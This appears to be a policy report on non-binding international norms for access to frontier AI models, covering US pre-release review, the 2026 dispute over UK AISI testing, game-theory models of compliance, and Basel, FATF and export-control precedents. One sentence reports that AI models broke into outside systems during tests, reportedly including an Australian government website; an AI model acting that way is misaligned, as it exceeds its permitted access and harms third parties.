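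Officials met technology companies on 4 August to finish the framework. It covers only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). Officials briefed invited companies and kept the document private. Semafor reported that this led others in the industry to worry that firms without a briefing would not know enough to take part. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear, including whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

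There is a case for keeping some thresholds secret, because a published threshold for hacking ability might reveal which attacks US agencies fear most or can detect. This reason does not apply to procedures, such as how an organisation gets onto the partner list, how much notice it receives before removal, and whom it can ask to reconsider. The five senators asked the administration about notice and appeals for companies, and about how it would avoid disrupting access for users in allied countries.

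### The request of September

AISI has never had a legal right to test American models, but developers have let it do so since 2023, usually before release. The United States has benefited. In 2025, AISI worked with CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, to find security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems (NIST, 2025). It also helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch.

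On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to US organisations only. It had left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations for the first time, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked for this, but could not confirm it. In August the Financial Times had already reported that the Cabinet Office wanted an urgent assessment of what Britain would risk by losing access to the newest models.

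OpenAI, by contrast, had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its public release that week. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, cited this in a letter to a parliamentary committee as evidence that the institute's relationships with developers were intact.

Later that month Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. Both companies launched new models on 22 September. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that a senior US official defended the request by saying "they're American companies" and called it the policy for every new frontier model.

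The official also gave a security reason. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reported that the White House wanted time to review the models and make sure American systems were secure before partners received them. This concern is reasonable because a model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software is most dangerous before anyone has repaired them, and every additional tester, even in a friendly country, is another possible source of leaks. AI models had also broken into outside systems during tests that summer, and their targets reportedly included an Australian government website.

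That reasoning could explain why OpenAI shared Astra while Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, if US agencies had finished with one model and not the other. It is less clear why AISI still lacked Mythos 5.1 three weeks after American organisations had received it. Testing should have been over by then, but repairs to American systems could take far longer, and the reports mention no deadline. Anthropic's motive is also uncertain, because the company declined to comment and Mint reports only that it appeared to have followed the request.

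Britain objected that AI risks cross borders and that no country can tackle them alone. This is also a security argument, because if AISI finds a flaw that CAISI missed, the developer can fix it for American users as well. AISI can only help in this way if it gets access to the model in time.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its position and that developers could again share models with AISI before release. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, who had lobbied for the change, confirmed the reversal the next day. He was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but said a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence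 of any outcome", NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported.

### An order and a request

The June order did far more damage, but Lutnick had put his demands in writing and cited legal powers, so lawyers could dispute them, Legion could sue, and members of Congress could question Kessler about them. Anthropic knew what it needed a licence for, and everyone could see when the requirement ended.

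British officials had much less information in September. They learned of the request from the press, and the reports describe no document, legal basis or procedure for an exception. AISI could not apply for a licence because nobody had formally required one. If Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request, then the request kept the model from AISI for about six weeks, more than twice as long as the June order lasted.

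Neither the White House's request nor the arrangement with AISI was legally binding, so Anthropic and OpenAI could lawfully have refused the request. According to Politico's account, relayed by Enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, they had to choose between disappointing AISI and angering the White House. The US government could follow its request with an order like the one in June, while Britain had no comparable way to make an American developer share a model.

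The two cases also put pressure on Washington in different ways. In June, Anthropic's American customers lost service too, which gave the company a commercial reason to settle quickly. In September, a testing institute in London was immediately affected, and the policy changed after a close ally lobbied against it. Reports of the reversal do not mention testers in any other country.

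## Why would anyone follow a rule that nobody enforces?

American developers let AISI test their models for years although no law required it. Arrangements like this sometimes hold because nobody would gain by breaking them. When somebody would gain, the penalty has to come from outside international law, such as from the other party, customers or a national court.

### Rules that nobody gains by breaking

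Suppose the AI testing institutes of two countries, A and B, want a common format for safety reports, and each prefers its own. If both use A's format, A gains 4 units of benefit and B gains 3. If both use B's, A gains 3 and B gains 4. If they use different formats, neither can use the other's reports and both get 0. Once they have settled on A's format, B would lose 3 by switching alone, and A would lose 4. Game theorists call this a coordination game. The agreement needs no enforcement, because whichever institute leaves it is immediately worse off.

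The two institutes may still argue for months over whose format to adopt. *International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) compares such disputes to the choice of an Olympic host. Several countries compete, the International Olympic Committee picks one, and the others do not hold rival games. The paper's other example is the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control, a non-binding agreement through which 27 members harmonise their ship inspections.

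Since any clear choice will do, officials can use whichever instrument is easiest to conclude. In the United States, a binding agreement requires formal authorisation that involves other agencies, while specialists can conclude a non-binding one among themselves. A treaty may still be worth the extra work if the parties suspect that their incentives will change, for instance because one institute might later gain by keeping its findings secret.

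### Rules that each side would like to break

Access to AI models often creates a harder problem. Suppose A supplies frontier models, B supplies chipmaking machines, and they promise not to cut off each other's customers without notice. In the table, restraint means keeping the promise, defection means breaking it, and A's payoff is listed first.

| | B shows restraint | B defects |
|---|---|---|
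| A shows restraint | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A and B face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gets more in the current round by defecting, whatever the other does. If they dealt with each other only once, both would defect and get 1, although both would get 3 if they cooperated.

Restraint becomes possible if they expect to deal with each other again. Suppose that each state detects a breach with probability p, and that once it does, both defect for good. Let w, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state gives to the next round compared with the present one. A can then work out whether a breach would pay:

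- Defecting gains A 2 units now, because it gets 5 instead of 3.
- If B detects the breach, A gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round. Those losses are worth 2w + 2w² + 2w³ and so on, which adds up to 2w/(1 − w).
- Since B detects the breach only with probability p, the expected loss is 2pw/(1 − w).
- A therefore keeps its promise if 2pw/(1 − w) is at least 2. This simplifies to pw ≥ 1 − w, and then to w ≥ 1/(1 + p).

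Restraint holds when w is at least 0.5 if detection is certain, or at least 0.8 if B detects only one breach in four. The threshold is the same for a state that plans to keep cheating until caught, because it faces the same calculation in each round.

The weight w reflects both patience and the chance that the arrangement survives. A government that values next year at 95 per cent of this year, but sees a 20 per cent chance that an election will end the arrangement, has a w of 0.76. It would keep the promise if a breach were certain to be detected, but break it if the chance of detection were one in four.

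This result assumes that the two states have equal stakes, that the payoffs stay the same, and that a detected breach comes to light before the next round. It also assumes that there is no known final round. If there were, both states would defect in it and so have no reason to hold back in the round before. The model leaves out false alarms, such as a technical outage that B mistakes for a cut-off. It also assumes that states never forgive a breach, which is unrealistic because permanent punishment hurts the punisher too. Even if w is high enough, restraint is possible but not guaranteed, because two states that expect the worst of each other can remain stuck in mutual defection.

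A promise that holds in normal times can fail in a crisis. If an emergency doubles the gain from defecting, from 2 to 4, for a single round, the promise holds only if w is at least 2/(2 + p). That is about 0.67 when detection is certain and 0.89 when the chance of detection is one in four.

Negotiators can make compliance more likely by choosing promises whose breach is easy to see. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) describes an example from oil pollution, though the rules there were binding. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited what tankers could discharge at sea, but actual discharges were three to thirty times the limit. Negotiators then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, which inspectors can check in port. A ship without the right certificate risked detention, which would cost its operator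 about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect. The penalty rose along with the chance of detection, so it is hard to tell which mattered more.

### Reciprocity and reputation

The restraint game relies on reciprocity, meaning each side holds back because the other does. This can work without legal force. The United States signed SALT II, an agreement with the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons, in 1979 but never ratified it. President Reagan said he would follow it anyway as long as the Soviet Union did, and both governments followed it for several years, as Guzman and Meyer recount.

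Reciprocity is weaker in large groups. If one small country breaks an environmental agreement, the other members are unlikely to start polluting again to punish it. Reciprocity also fails when one side has little to withhold, as is true of many states that depend on foreign AI models.

Reputation can help in both situations because it involves states that were not party to the dispute. A government known for keeping difficult promises can ask for more in return for its next one. But other governments have to learn of the breach and agree on who was at fault, which is difficult when the parties give different accounts and no neutral body decides between them. A state also has thousands of commitments, so a single breach may hardly affect its standing. Researchers disagree about whether distrust on one subject carries over to others. A non-binding promise also puts less reputation at stake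 than a treaty does.

### Markets, national law and officials

Companies may adopt an international standard before any government requires it, because lenders, insurers or customers ask for it. A hospital group could refuse to buy from an AI developer that did not promise to give notice before withdrawing a model. This pressure depends on the buyer having an alternative. A hospital that needs the only model that can do a certain job will probably accept the developer's terms. No promise from the developer would protect the hospital against a government order.

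Writing a norm into national law creates a stronger penalty for breaking it, because companies have to obey the law. Bank regulators made the Basel capital standards binding this way. The norm still leaves the state free to repeal that law, so this approach works best for norms about what companies should do, and less well for norms meant to restrain the government.

In networks of experts, the pressure to comply is more personal. *On compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) cites the trade lawyer Robert Hudec's account of the early meetings of the GATT, the post-war trade agreement. For most of the GATT's first decade, the delegates were largely the people who had drafted it, and breaking rules they had helped to write would have embarrassed them. Such networks also pass on information and settle small problems before ministers hear of them. They are vulnerable once politicians get involved,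 as AISI found in September 2026.

### Why states avoid treaties they could have

The political scientist Charles Lipson argued in 1991 that informal agreements are quicker, less visible, and easier to conclude because they avoid ratification. Guzman and Meyer think this explains less than it seems to. Most governments have no independent legislature that could block a treaty, and even an American president can make some binding agreements without Congress. Informality by itself also doesn't make a text easier to amend if every participant still has to agree.

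One explanation starts from the harm done by broken promises. A company that breaks a contract pays damages to the other company, but when a state breaks a treaty and loses reputation, nobody receives anything. Suppose negotiators imagine 100 equally likely futures. In 80 of them, the state would keep its promise whether or not it was binding. In 5, it would keep the promise only if it were in a treaty, which would gain the parties 10 units each time, or 50 in total. In the remaining 15, it would break even a treaty, which would do 4 units more damage each time than breaking a non-binding promise, or 60 in total. The parties therefore do better with the non-binding version. If a treaty instead made the difference in 7 futures and failed in 13, the parties would gain 70 units and lose 52, so they should sign one.

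This reasoning fits AI access rather well. A government that expects to restrict models in any serious security scare can foresee many situations in which it would break a treaty, so it has good reason to offer only a non-binding promise.

Uncertainty is another reason. A rule about today's most capable models may be useless in two years, and Abbott and Snidal argue that soft agreements let states learn before they commit further. Guzman and Meyer add that a leading state can more easily break a non-binding rule openly and invite the others to accept a new version, as the United States did when it negotiated nuclear trade with India contrary to the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. This can update an obsolete rule without years of negotiation, but it mostly helps states that the others cannot ignore.

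Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, treats an agreement's legal force, how much it demands and how it is monitored as separate choices. A government that accepts a non-binding text should therefore also be able to get a more demanding promise in return, such as a fixed notice period before a model is withdrawn.

Explanations of this kind assume that states choose the form that best solves their common problem. Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, finds that this approach dominates research on informal bodies. But an agreement may also be informal because a powerful state refuses a formal one. Koremenos (2014) quotes the legal scholar Cogan's view that informal agreements match authority to differences in power that states cannot acknowledge formally. Weaker states may still be better off with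 such an agreement than with none, but its informality does not show that the form suits them.

Informality also makes it harder to judge which governments are sincere. Governments that spend years negotiating and ratifying a treaty show that they value it. Verdier points out in *The Dilemma of Informal Governance* that informal agreements remove both this effort and the signal it provides, so a state that never intended to cooperate may exploit one that does.

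### Compliance and changed behaviour

A state complies with a norm if its conduct matches the text, but the norm has influenced the state only if the state would otherwise have acted differently. A country without any AI developers would comply with a promise not to withdraw frontier models from foreigners, but the promise would not have changed its conduct.

Chayes and Chayes assume that states tend to keep their agreements. They accept that nobody can prove either this or the opposite assumption, that states break agreements whenever it suits them. They attribute many breaches to ambiguous texts, governments' lack of money or staff, or changed circumstances, rather than to deliberate choice. They recommend clearer procedures for disputes, practical help and more openness about what each party is doing. They also think an agreement needs only an "acceptable" level of compliance, given what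 it is meant to protect.

Downs and colleagues reply that high compliance may only show that states choose easy promises. They imagine a school board member who attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by three quarters. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless, without checking whether the orchestras that rehearse less switched to easier music. States likewise choose their agreements, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect to break.

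The "depth" of an agreement is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. SALT II was shallow by this measure, because its limits fitted both sides' existing plans and let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Both governments followed it for years without ratification, but this is therefore weaker evidence for reciprocity than it first appears.

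In their model of two countries that each start with tariffs of 100 per cent, deeper promises also need larger penalties. To sustain a 5 per cent tariff cut, each country must be ready to punish a breach for two periods. Even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the agreement. This result assumes a w of 0.95, so less patient governments could sustain only smaller cuts.

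The historical evidence is mixed. Some breaches were clearly deliberate. Under the naval limits of the 1920s, a Japanese and an Italian cruiser each exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent, which is difficult to blame on vague wording or a lack of staff. Trade rules and their enforcement became stricter together, as the theory predicts. But Downs and colleagues concede that the nuclear and conventional arms agreements at the end of the Cold War made deep cuts without provisions for enforcement. They discount these cases because the Soviet Union collapsed, although it had signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles with the United States four years earlier, in 1987. They also accept that new technology, prices and ideas have produced more cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

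Their criticism of compliance statistics is still convincing, because we learn little from a high compliance rate unless we know how demanding the promises were. Non-binding norms could be useful even under their theory, since the penalties can come from individual states or domestic law without an international court. Chayes and Chayes's argument is more useful for judging individual breaches. If a ministry misses a deadline because only two people work on the subject, more staff may help where a threat would not.

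### Tests for the historical cases

Norms in banking, export control and other fields can guide an AI access norm only if they changed what states did. Five questions help to establish whether they did.

1. What would the participants have done anyway? Their conduct just before they accepted the norm, the earlier trend and the conduct of similar outsiders all give a rough answer. Most of the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals, for example, came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol, so crediting the treaty with all of them would be a mistake. Average figures can also hide who had to change, because powerful states can often shape a text to fit what they already do.

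2. Did anyone keep the promise when it was costly? Such cases are rare. The political scientist Robert Keohane, whose survey Chayes and Chayes cite, went through two hundred years of American foreign relations and found only forty interesting cases in which the government seriously considered breaking an inconvenient commitment. AISI's three quiet years of testing are weak evidence for the same reason, since no public dispute had yet forced developers to choose between the institute and the White House.

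3. Could others see a breach, and what did it cost the offender? A norm with no recorded breaches may have been well kept or badly monitored. If breaches were public and nothing followed, later compliance probably had another cause.

4. Which mechanism produced the change? If companies obeyed because national law required it, the norm may have mattered by supplying the text of that law. If a powerful state threatened outsiders with exclusion from its markets, the case is poor evidence for what a voluntary norm could do without such a threat.

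5. Did the changed conduct solve the problem? Members of the international whaling convention fully respected their quotas, and whale numbers crashed because the quotas were too high. An access norm could fail in the same way if every government gave the promised notice and hospitals still had no other model to switch to when it ran out.

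## How did voluntary standards spread in banking and anti-money-laundering?

Bank supervisors agreed on a common capital standard in 1988, and governments have had common standards against money laundering since 1990. Neither is binding under international law, yet most countries have written both into their own laws, partly because their banks need to do business in financial centres such as New York and London. This pressure has worked much better on small countries than on the United States or the European Union.

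### How the Basel standard measures a bank's capital

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a group of central banks and bank supervisors. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, an association of rich countries, founded it at the end of 1974 after the German bank Herstatt failed. Members decide by consensus. According to its *Charter*, the committee's decisions "do not have legal force", but each member commits to write the standards into domestic law by an agreed date and to let the others review the result.

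A bank's capital is money from shareholders and past profits that it does not have to repay. If a bank finances $100 of loans with $92 of deposits and $8 of capital, it can lose $5 and still repay its depositors in full. Shareholders often prefer less capital, because each dollar they invest then earns more in good years. A country that required more capital than its neighbours could put its own banks at a disadvantage. In the early 1980s, capital ratios were falling while a debt crisis in Latin America made lending riskier. According to the Basel Committee's history of its work, its members wanted to stop the decline and end the advantage of banks from lenient countries.

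The 1988 accord required banks to hold capital of at least 8 per cent of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets by multiplying each asset by a fixed weight for its risk. The example below uses the 1988 weights.

| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds of a rich country's government | $100 million | 0% | $0 |
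| Home loans | $200 million | 50% | $100 million |
| Loans to companies | $100 million | 100% | $100 million |
| Total | $400 million | | $200 million |

This bank needs $16 million of capital, which is 8 per cent of $200 million. If it has only $14 million, its ratio is 7 per cent and it breaks the rule. It can raise another $2 million of capital, or sell $25 million of company loans and buy government bonds with the proceeds. The sale cuts its risk-weighted assets to $175 million, and $14 million is 8 per cent of that. Supervisors in Tokyo and Frankfurt would get the same answer from the same figures, so a shortfall is hard to dispute.

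The 1988 weights were also crude. They depended on the category of borrower, as *International banking regulation* explains, so a loan to a failing company needed as much capital as a loan to a healthy one. Basel II, the 2004 revision, took account of the individual borrower and let large banks estimate risks with their own models. These banks could then reduce their required capital by producing lower risk estimates.

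The committee limited this in 2017 with an "output floor", as part of the Basel III reforms that followed the financial crisis. A bank that uses its own models must report total risk-weighted assets of at least 72.5 per cent of the figure under the standard weights. If the bank in the example calculated $120 million with its models, it would have to use $145 million instead, and its minimum capital would rise from $9.6 million to $11.6 million.

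### From committee text to national law

Members adopted the first accord quickly. In September 1993 the committee confirmed that all Group of Ten banks with substantial international business met the minimum. Almost every other country with internationally active banks eventually adopted the accord, although most had no seat on the committee when it wrote the standard.

Countries outside the Basel Committee had commercial reasons to adopt its standards. A bank that met them could more easily borrow from foreign banks and open branches abroad. Since 1991, US law has required the Federal Reserve to consider how thoroughly a foreign bank's home authorities supervise it before admitting the bank. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank also assess countries' bank supervision against the committee's principles.

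Some members may have felt similar pressure before the accord existed. In January 1987 the United States and Britain announced a joint capital standard, and other governments had reason to fear that the two would apply it to foreign banks in New York and London. The political scientists Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argued in *Redistributive Cooperation* (1998) that American politicians wanted an international accord largely to shift the cost of regulation onto foreign banks, above all Japanese ones. On this account, Japan was formally free to reject the accord, but doing so would probably have worsened its access to the two largest financial centres.

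Countries enforce these standards day to day through national law. In September 2026 the Reserve Bank of India issued its final rules on market risk, the risk of losses from changes in prices, to bring Indian law closer to Basel III. According to ANI's *RBI issues final Basel III market risk capital rules for banks* (2026), commercial banks must apply them from 1 April 2027.

Adopting the standard did not guarantee safe banks. By the committee's own account, banks entered the 2007–09 crisis with too much debt relative to their capital, and many people stopped believing the capital ratios banks reported. The banks had largely complied with the standard, but it measured some of their risks badly.

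### Reviews that large members can ignore

In 2012 the committee began checking whether members' rules matched its standards. Reviewers from other member countries compare a country's rules with the standards, grade each component on a four-step scale and publish the result. By 2016 they had reviewed every member's main capital rules, and many countries corrected some of their rules during their reviews.

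The Basel Committee graded the largest markets lower than other jurisdictions on compliance with its standards. Its 2014 *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* report on the European Union found eight of 14 components fully compliant, but graded the rules for banks' own credit-risk models "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest grade. Its report on the United States found seven of 13 components compliant and two materially non-compliant. Overall, the EU was "materially non-compliant", the United States was "largely compliant", and every other jurisdiction reviewed by then was "compliant", according to Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III*.

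Members have also been late to adopt the last Basel III standards, which were due on 1 January 2023, with five more years for some elements. The Basel Committee reports that three quarters of members had published all the necessary rules by 30 September 2026, but only 47 per cent had put them all into effect. The output floor was in force in about 85 per cent of members and the new market-risk standard in just over 40 per cent. The committee still expects nearly all members to finish by mid-2027.

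The United States has not yet published final rules. In July 2023 its regulators first proposed rules that would have raised capital requirements for the affected banks by an estimated 16 per cent. A revised plan in 2024 reduced the increase to 9 per cent for the largest banks, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). On 19 March 2026 the regulators started again with three proposals. They expected these to "modestly decrease" the capital in the banking system but leave it far above its level before the crisis, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026).

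Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* estimates that capital requirements would fall by up to 4.8 per cent for the largest banks if regulators adopt all three proposals. Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* estimates 2.4 per cent, perhaps because it leaves out the separate proposal on extra capital for the very largest banks. Both estimate a cut of almost 8 per cent for small banks.

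Part of the cut comes from the weights, which attract less public attention than the 8 per cent ratio. Regulators propose to lower the weight for company loans from 100 to 95 per cent for all but the largest banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026). For the bank in the example, this change alone would reduce risk-weighted assets to $195 million and minimum capital by 2.5 per cent, to $15.6 million, even though the ratio would still be 8 per cent.

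The American proposal also leaves out the output floor. This omission matters less because the largest US banks would no longer use their own models for credit risk, though they could still use them for market risk. The proposal also sets no date for banks to comply, and Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) warned in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that without one, banks' risk teams would struggle to get money for the work. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December 2026 that she expected a final vote by the end of the month (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*).

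Other members have responded by reconsidering their own rules. Wilkes (2026) reports in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* that the Commission plans to change its market-risk rules permanently so that European banks can compete on equal terms with American ones. Wilkes (2026) also notes in *Europe’s next chore* that the EU faces difficult decisions about its own floor because the American rules lack one. The committee does not plan to publish its review of the new American risk weights until the second quarter of 2029, more than eleven years after members agreed on the standard.

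### How the FATF evaluates and lists countries

The Group of Seven founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering, which means disguising criminal profits as lawful income. Under its 40 Recommendations, governments should make money laundering and terrorist financing crimes, and require banks to identify their customers, find out who really owns client companies and report suspicious transactions. The Recommendations are not a treaty, and the FATF cannot fine anyone. It has about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to the Recommendations, most through regional bodies.

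The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) relies on a form of peer review called mutual evaluation. Officials from other countries study a country's laws, interview its police, supervisors and banks, and write a report for the members to discuss and approve. They give the country one set of grades for its laws and another for how well those laws work in practice. A country with poor grades usually has a year to improve. If it does not improve enough, the FATF can put it on a public list and agree on an action plan with its government. To get off the list, the country must complete the plan, and assessors visit to confirm this.

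The FATF published its first blacklist in June 2000, with 15 countries and territories, and added eight more in 2001. None of the 23 was a member at the time, and the FATF had removed them all by October 2006. Many governments objected that members had judged outsiders by a process they did not apply to themselves. The FATF now evaluates members and non-members the same way, and has since listed members such as Iceland and Turkey.

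The FATF now keeps two lists. For countries on the blacklist, which has long included Iran and North Korea, it asks governments to require extra checks and, in the worst cases, to restrict financial dealings. The grey list is for countries that have agreed to fix their weaknesses. The FATF does not ask banks to apply extra checks to all business with these countries. Grey-listing "imposes no formal transaction restrictions", according to *Do Warnings Change Behavior*, a study published by the Inter-American Development Bank.

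Banks may react to a grey-listing anyway. Suppose a small African bank needs its dollar account at a New York bank to pay for its customers' imports. The New York bank earns $50,000 a year from the account and spends $35,000 checking its payments. After the African bank's country is grey-listed, compliance staff look at more payments, and the cost rises to $60,000. The account now loses $10,000 a year, so the New York bank closes it. Closing it also avoids the risk of a large fine from American regulators if a criminal payment slipped through.

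### What a listing changes

Julia Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) tests whether listing changed national law by comparing how soon listed and unlisted countries made terrorist financing a crime in the way the FATF requires. Listed countries did so sooner, and the difference was larger for countries with closer ties to international financial markets. This supports the view that governments were reacting to pressure from banks and investors, because embarrassment alone should affect a financially isolated country just as much. However, the FATF does not choose countries at random, and those it lists start with weaker laws and so have more to correct.

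*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an IMF working paper, looked for the financial pressure itself and found a "large and statistically significant reduction in capital inflows" after grey-listing. But a country with a weak economy or a corrupt government may lose investment with or without a listing. Kida and Paetzold used a method called double lasso to account for this, according to The Shift News' *Malta’s foreign capital inflow could drop by €250m if greylisted*. Generally, an algorithm searches a long list of economic and political variables for those that help predict capital flows, and then for those that help predict listing. Researchers then estimate the effect of listing while holding both groups of variables constant. The method cannot correct for unmeasured factors, such as a bank scandal that frightened investors and also drew the FATF's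 attention.

Banks know months before a listing that an evaluation is going badly, and some may leave early. Comparing the weeks before and after the announcement would then miss part of the effect, so *Do Warnings Change Behavior* combines a test for sudden changes around the announcement with a longer comparison across countries and years.

Payment records suggest a more limited effect. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki, in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (2016), used data from SWIFT, the network through which banks send each other payment instructions. They found that listed countries received up to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad, but the number they sent did not change. Together these studies make it likely that listing costs many countries money, but the size of the loss is much less certain.

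### Good laws on paper and costs for poorer countries

A government under this pressure needs to satisfy the assessors, and passing a law is much faster than training police or investigating companies. The FATF therefore introduced its separate grades for practical results in 2013.

In an experiment described in *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and emailed thousands of firms that set up companies for clients, in more than 180 countries. Under the FATF's standard, such firms should find out who their client really is, but nearly half of those that replied did not ask for proper identification. Firms in tax havens, which had been under heavy international pressure, followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States, which had little reason to fear a listing. Pressure therefore seems to have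 changed behaviour in some of the places where governments applied it.

Listings are also hard on poor countries. A ministry with a handful of specialists may have to spend years on an action plan that covers even crimes that are rare in the country. When foreign banks close accounts, importers and families who receive money from relatives abroad have to pay more or use informal dealers, who are harder for the police to monitor. These people had no influence on the laws that led to the listing. In October 2024 the FATF changed its criteria to focus on its members, rich countries and countries with large financial sectors, which it expected could halve the number of poor countries under review. The change will help countries that might otherwise have been listed in future, but it also suggests that the FATF had been listing many countries that mattered little to global money laundering.

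### Who did the enforcing

Both systems relied on more than goodwill. The FATF supplied information about countries, and governments with large markets gave banks a legal reason to use it. EU law, for example, requires banks to apply extra checks to business involving countries on an EU list that closely follows the FATF's. American fines made banks around the world cautious. Without these laws, a bank in New York would have had much less reason to close the African bank's account. Under the tests for historical cases, the FATF is strong evidence that a non-binding standard can spread, but weak evidence that it can spread without coercion.

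The Basel standards depended less on threats, at least among the members. Each country's supervisors wanted safer banks, and a common minimum let them require more capital without their banks losing business to those in other member countries. This shared interest explains the quick adoption of the first accord better than it explains the present delays. The United States can write weaker rules without losing access to a financial centre, because it has the most important one. For the EU, the main drawback of strict rules is now that American competitors may not face them.

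### What would have to be true of AI

A poor FATF grade was costly for three reasons. The country needed a service it could not easily replace, such as dollar payments. Private companies controlled that service and could lose money if they ignored the grade. The assessors could also learn enough about the country for banks to take their judgement seriously.

A norm about how recipient states behave could meet these conditions. Suppose supplier states wanted every country with large data centres to check who rents advanced chips there, and published a list of countries that did not. Those countries need American chips. Chip sellers already have to investigate data centres' customers under the US rule of November 2026, so they would have good reason to consult the list. Assessors could inspect customer records. Many governments would probably tighten their laws, as they did for the FATF. The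 side effects would probably be similar too. The Jakarta bank could find foreign AI services harder to get because of failures in Indonesian data centres it had never used.

If the norm instead required supplier states to give notice before withdrawing a model, assessors could easily see a breach, but a poor grade would hurt the United States only if foreign customers could take their business elsewhere. Defenders who lost Mythos 5 in June 2026 had no equally good replacement, if Anthropic's description of the model was right. For a poor grade to have an effect, another country would have to offer a comparable model, which a list by itself would not create, and enough large buyers would have to prefer that model after a breach for American developers to notice the loss.

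The 1988 Basel Accord suggests another way to influence a supplier state. The United States accepted limits on its own banks partly because it wanted Japanese banks to face the same limits. It might similarly accept a notice period if recipient states offered something it wanted in return, such as reliable checks on who uses American chips.

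## What have voluntary export-control groups achieved?

Unlike the FATF, which could count on banks to avoid the countries it listed, governments that control exports of weapons technology have mostly had to rely on each other. Since the 1970s they have formed four voluntary groups, whose members control the same items and tell each other which sales they have refused. The groups have probably made some weapons programmes slower and more expensive, though much of that effect came from national laws and American pressure. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, many members have agreed on new controls outside the groups.

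### How members coordinate refusals

| Group | Began | Members | What it covers | If another member has refused the same sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) | 1975 | 48 | Nuclear material, equipment and related industrial goods | Consult that member before approving |
| Australia Group | 1985 | 42 countries and the EU | Chemicals, biological agents and equipment for making weapons from them | Consult that member before approving |
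| Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) | 1987 | 35 | Missiles, rockets, drones and their parts | Consult that member before approving |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | 42 | Conventional arms and goods with military uses | Tell the other members after approving, for sensitive goods |

None of these groups is based on a treaty. Members agree by consensus on a list of items to control, and each government then writes the list into its own law and decides who gets an export licence. Many of the items are "dual-use", meaning they have both civilian and military uses.

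Control-list entries are often precise. The MTCR's strictest category covers rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Bowen (1997), in *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, traces these figures to the estimated weight of a simple nuclear warhead and to distances in the Middle East. Members are expected to refuse almost all exports in this category.

Other countries use the lists too. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025) describes that group's lists as de facto international standards. The EU copies the groups' decisions into its control list, which Norway then copies, according to Mondaq's *EU Updates Annex I To The Dual-use Regulation* (2026).

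Suppose Germany refuses to let a company sell a chemical reactor abroad because it suspects the buyer of making nerve gas. The refusal achieves nothing if an Italian company then sells the buyer the same reactor. Germany therefore notifies the rest of the Australia Group. Under the group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), Italy may license an "essentially identical" export only after consulting Germany. Officials call this a no-undercut policy. Italy can still approve the sale, but neither country has to worry that the other will quietly take its customers.

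For equipment, the policy applies only if the Italian reactor has similar specifications and goes to the same recipient, so a buyer might avoid it by setting up a new company. The policy also leaves out "catch-all" refusals, in which a government stops the sale of an unlisted item because it might end up in a weapons programme.

Under the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Initial Elements* (1996), members do not have to refuse a sale because another member has refused it. If a member approves a sensitive sale that another refused in the past three years, it only has to report the approval within 60 days.

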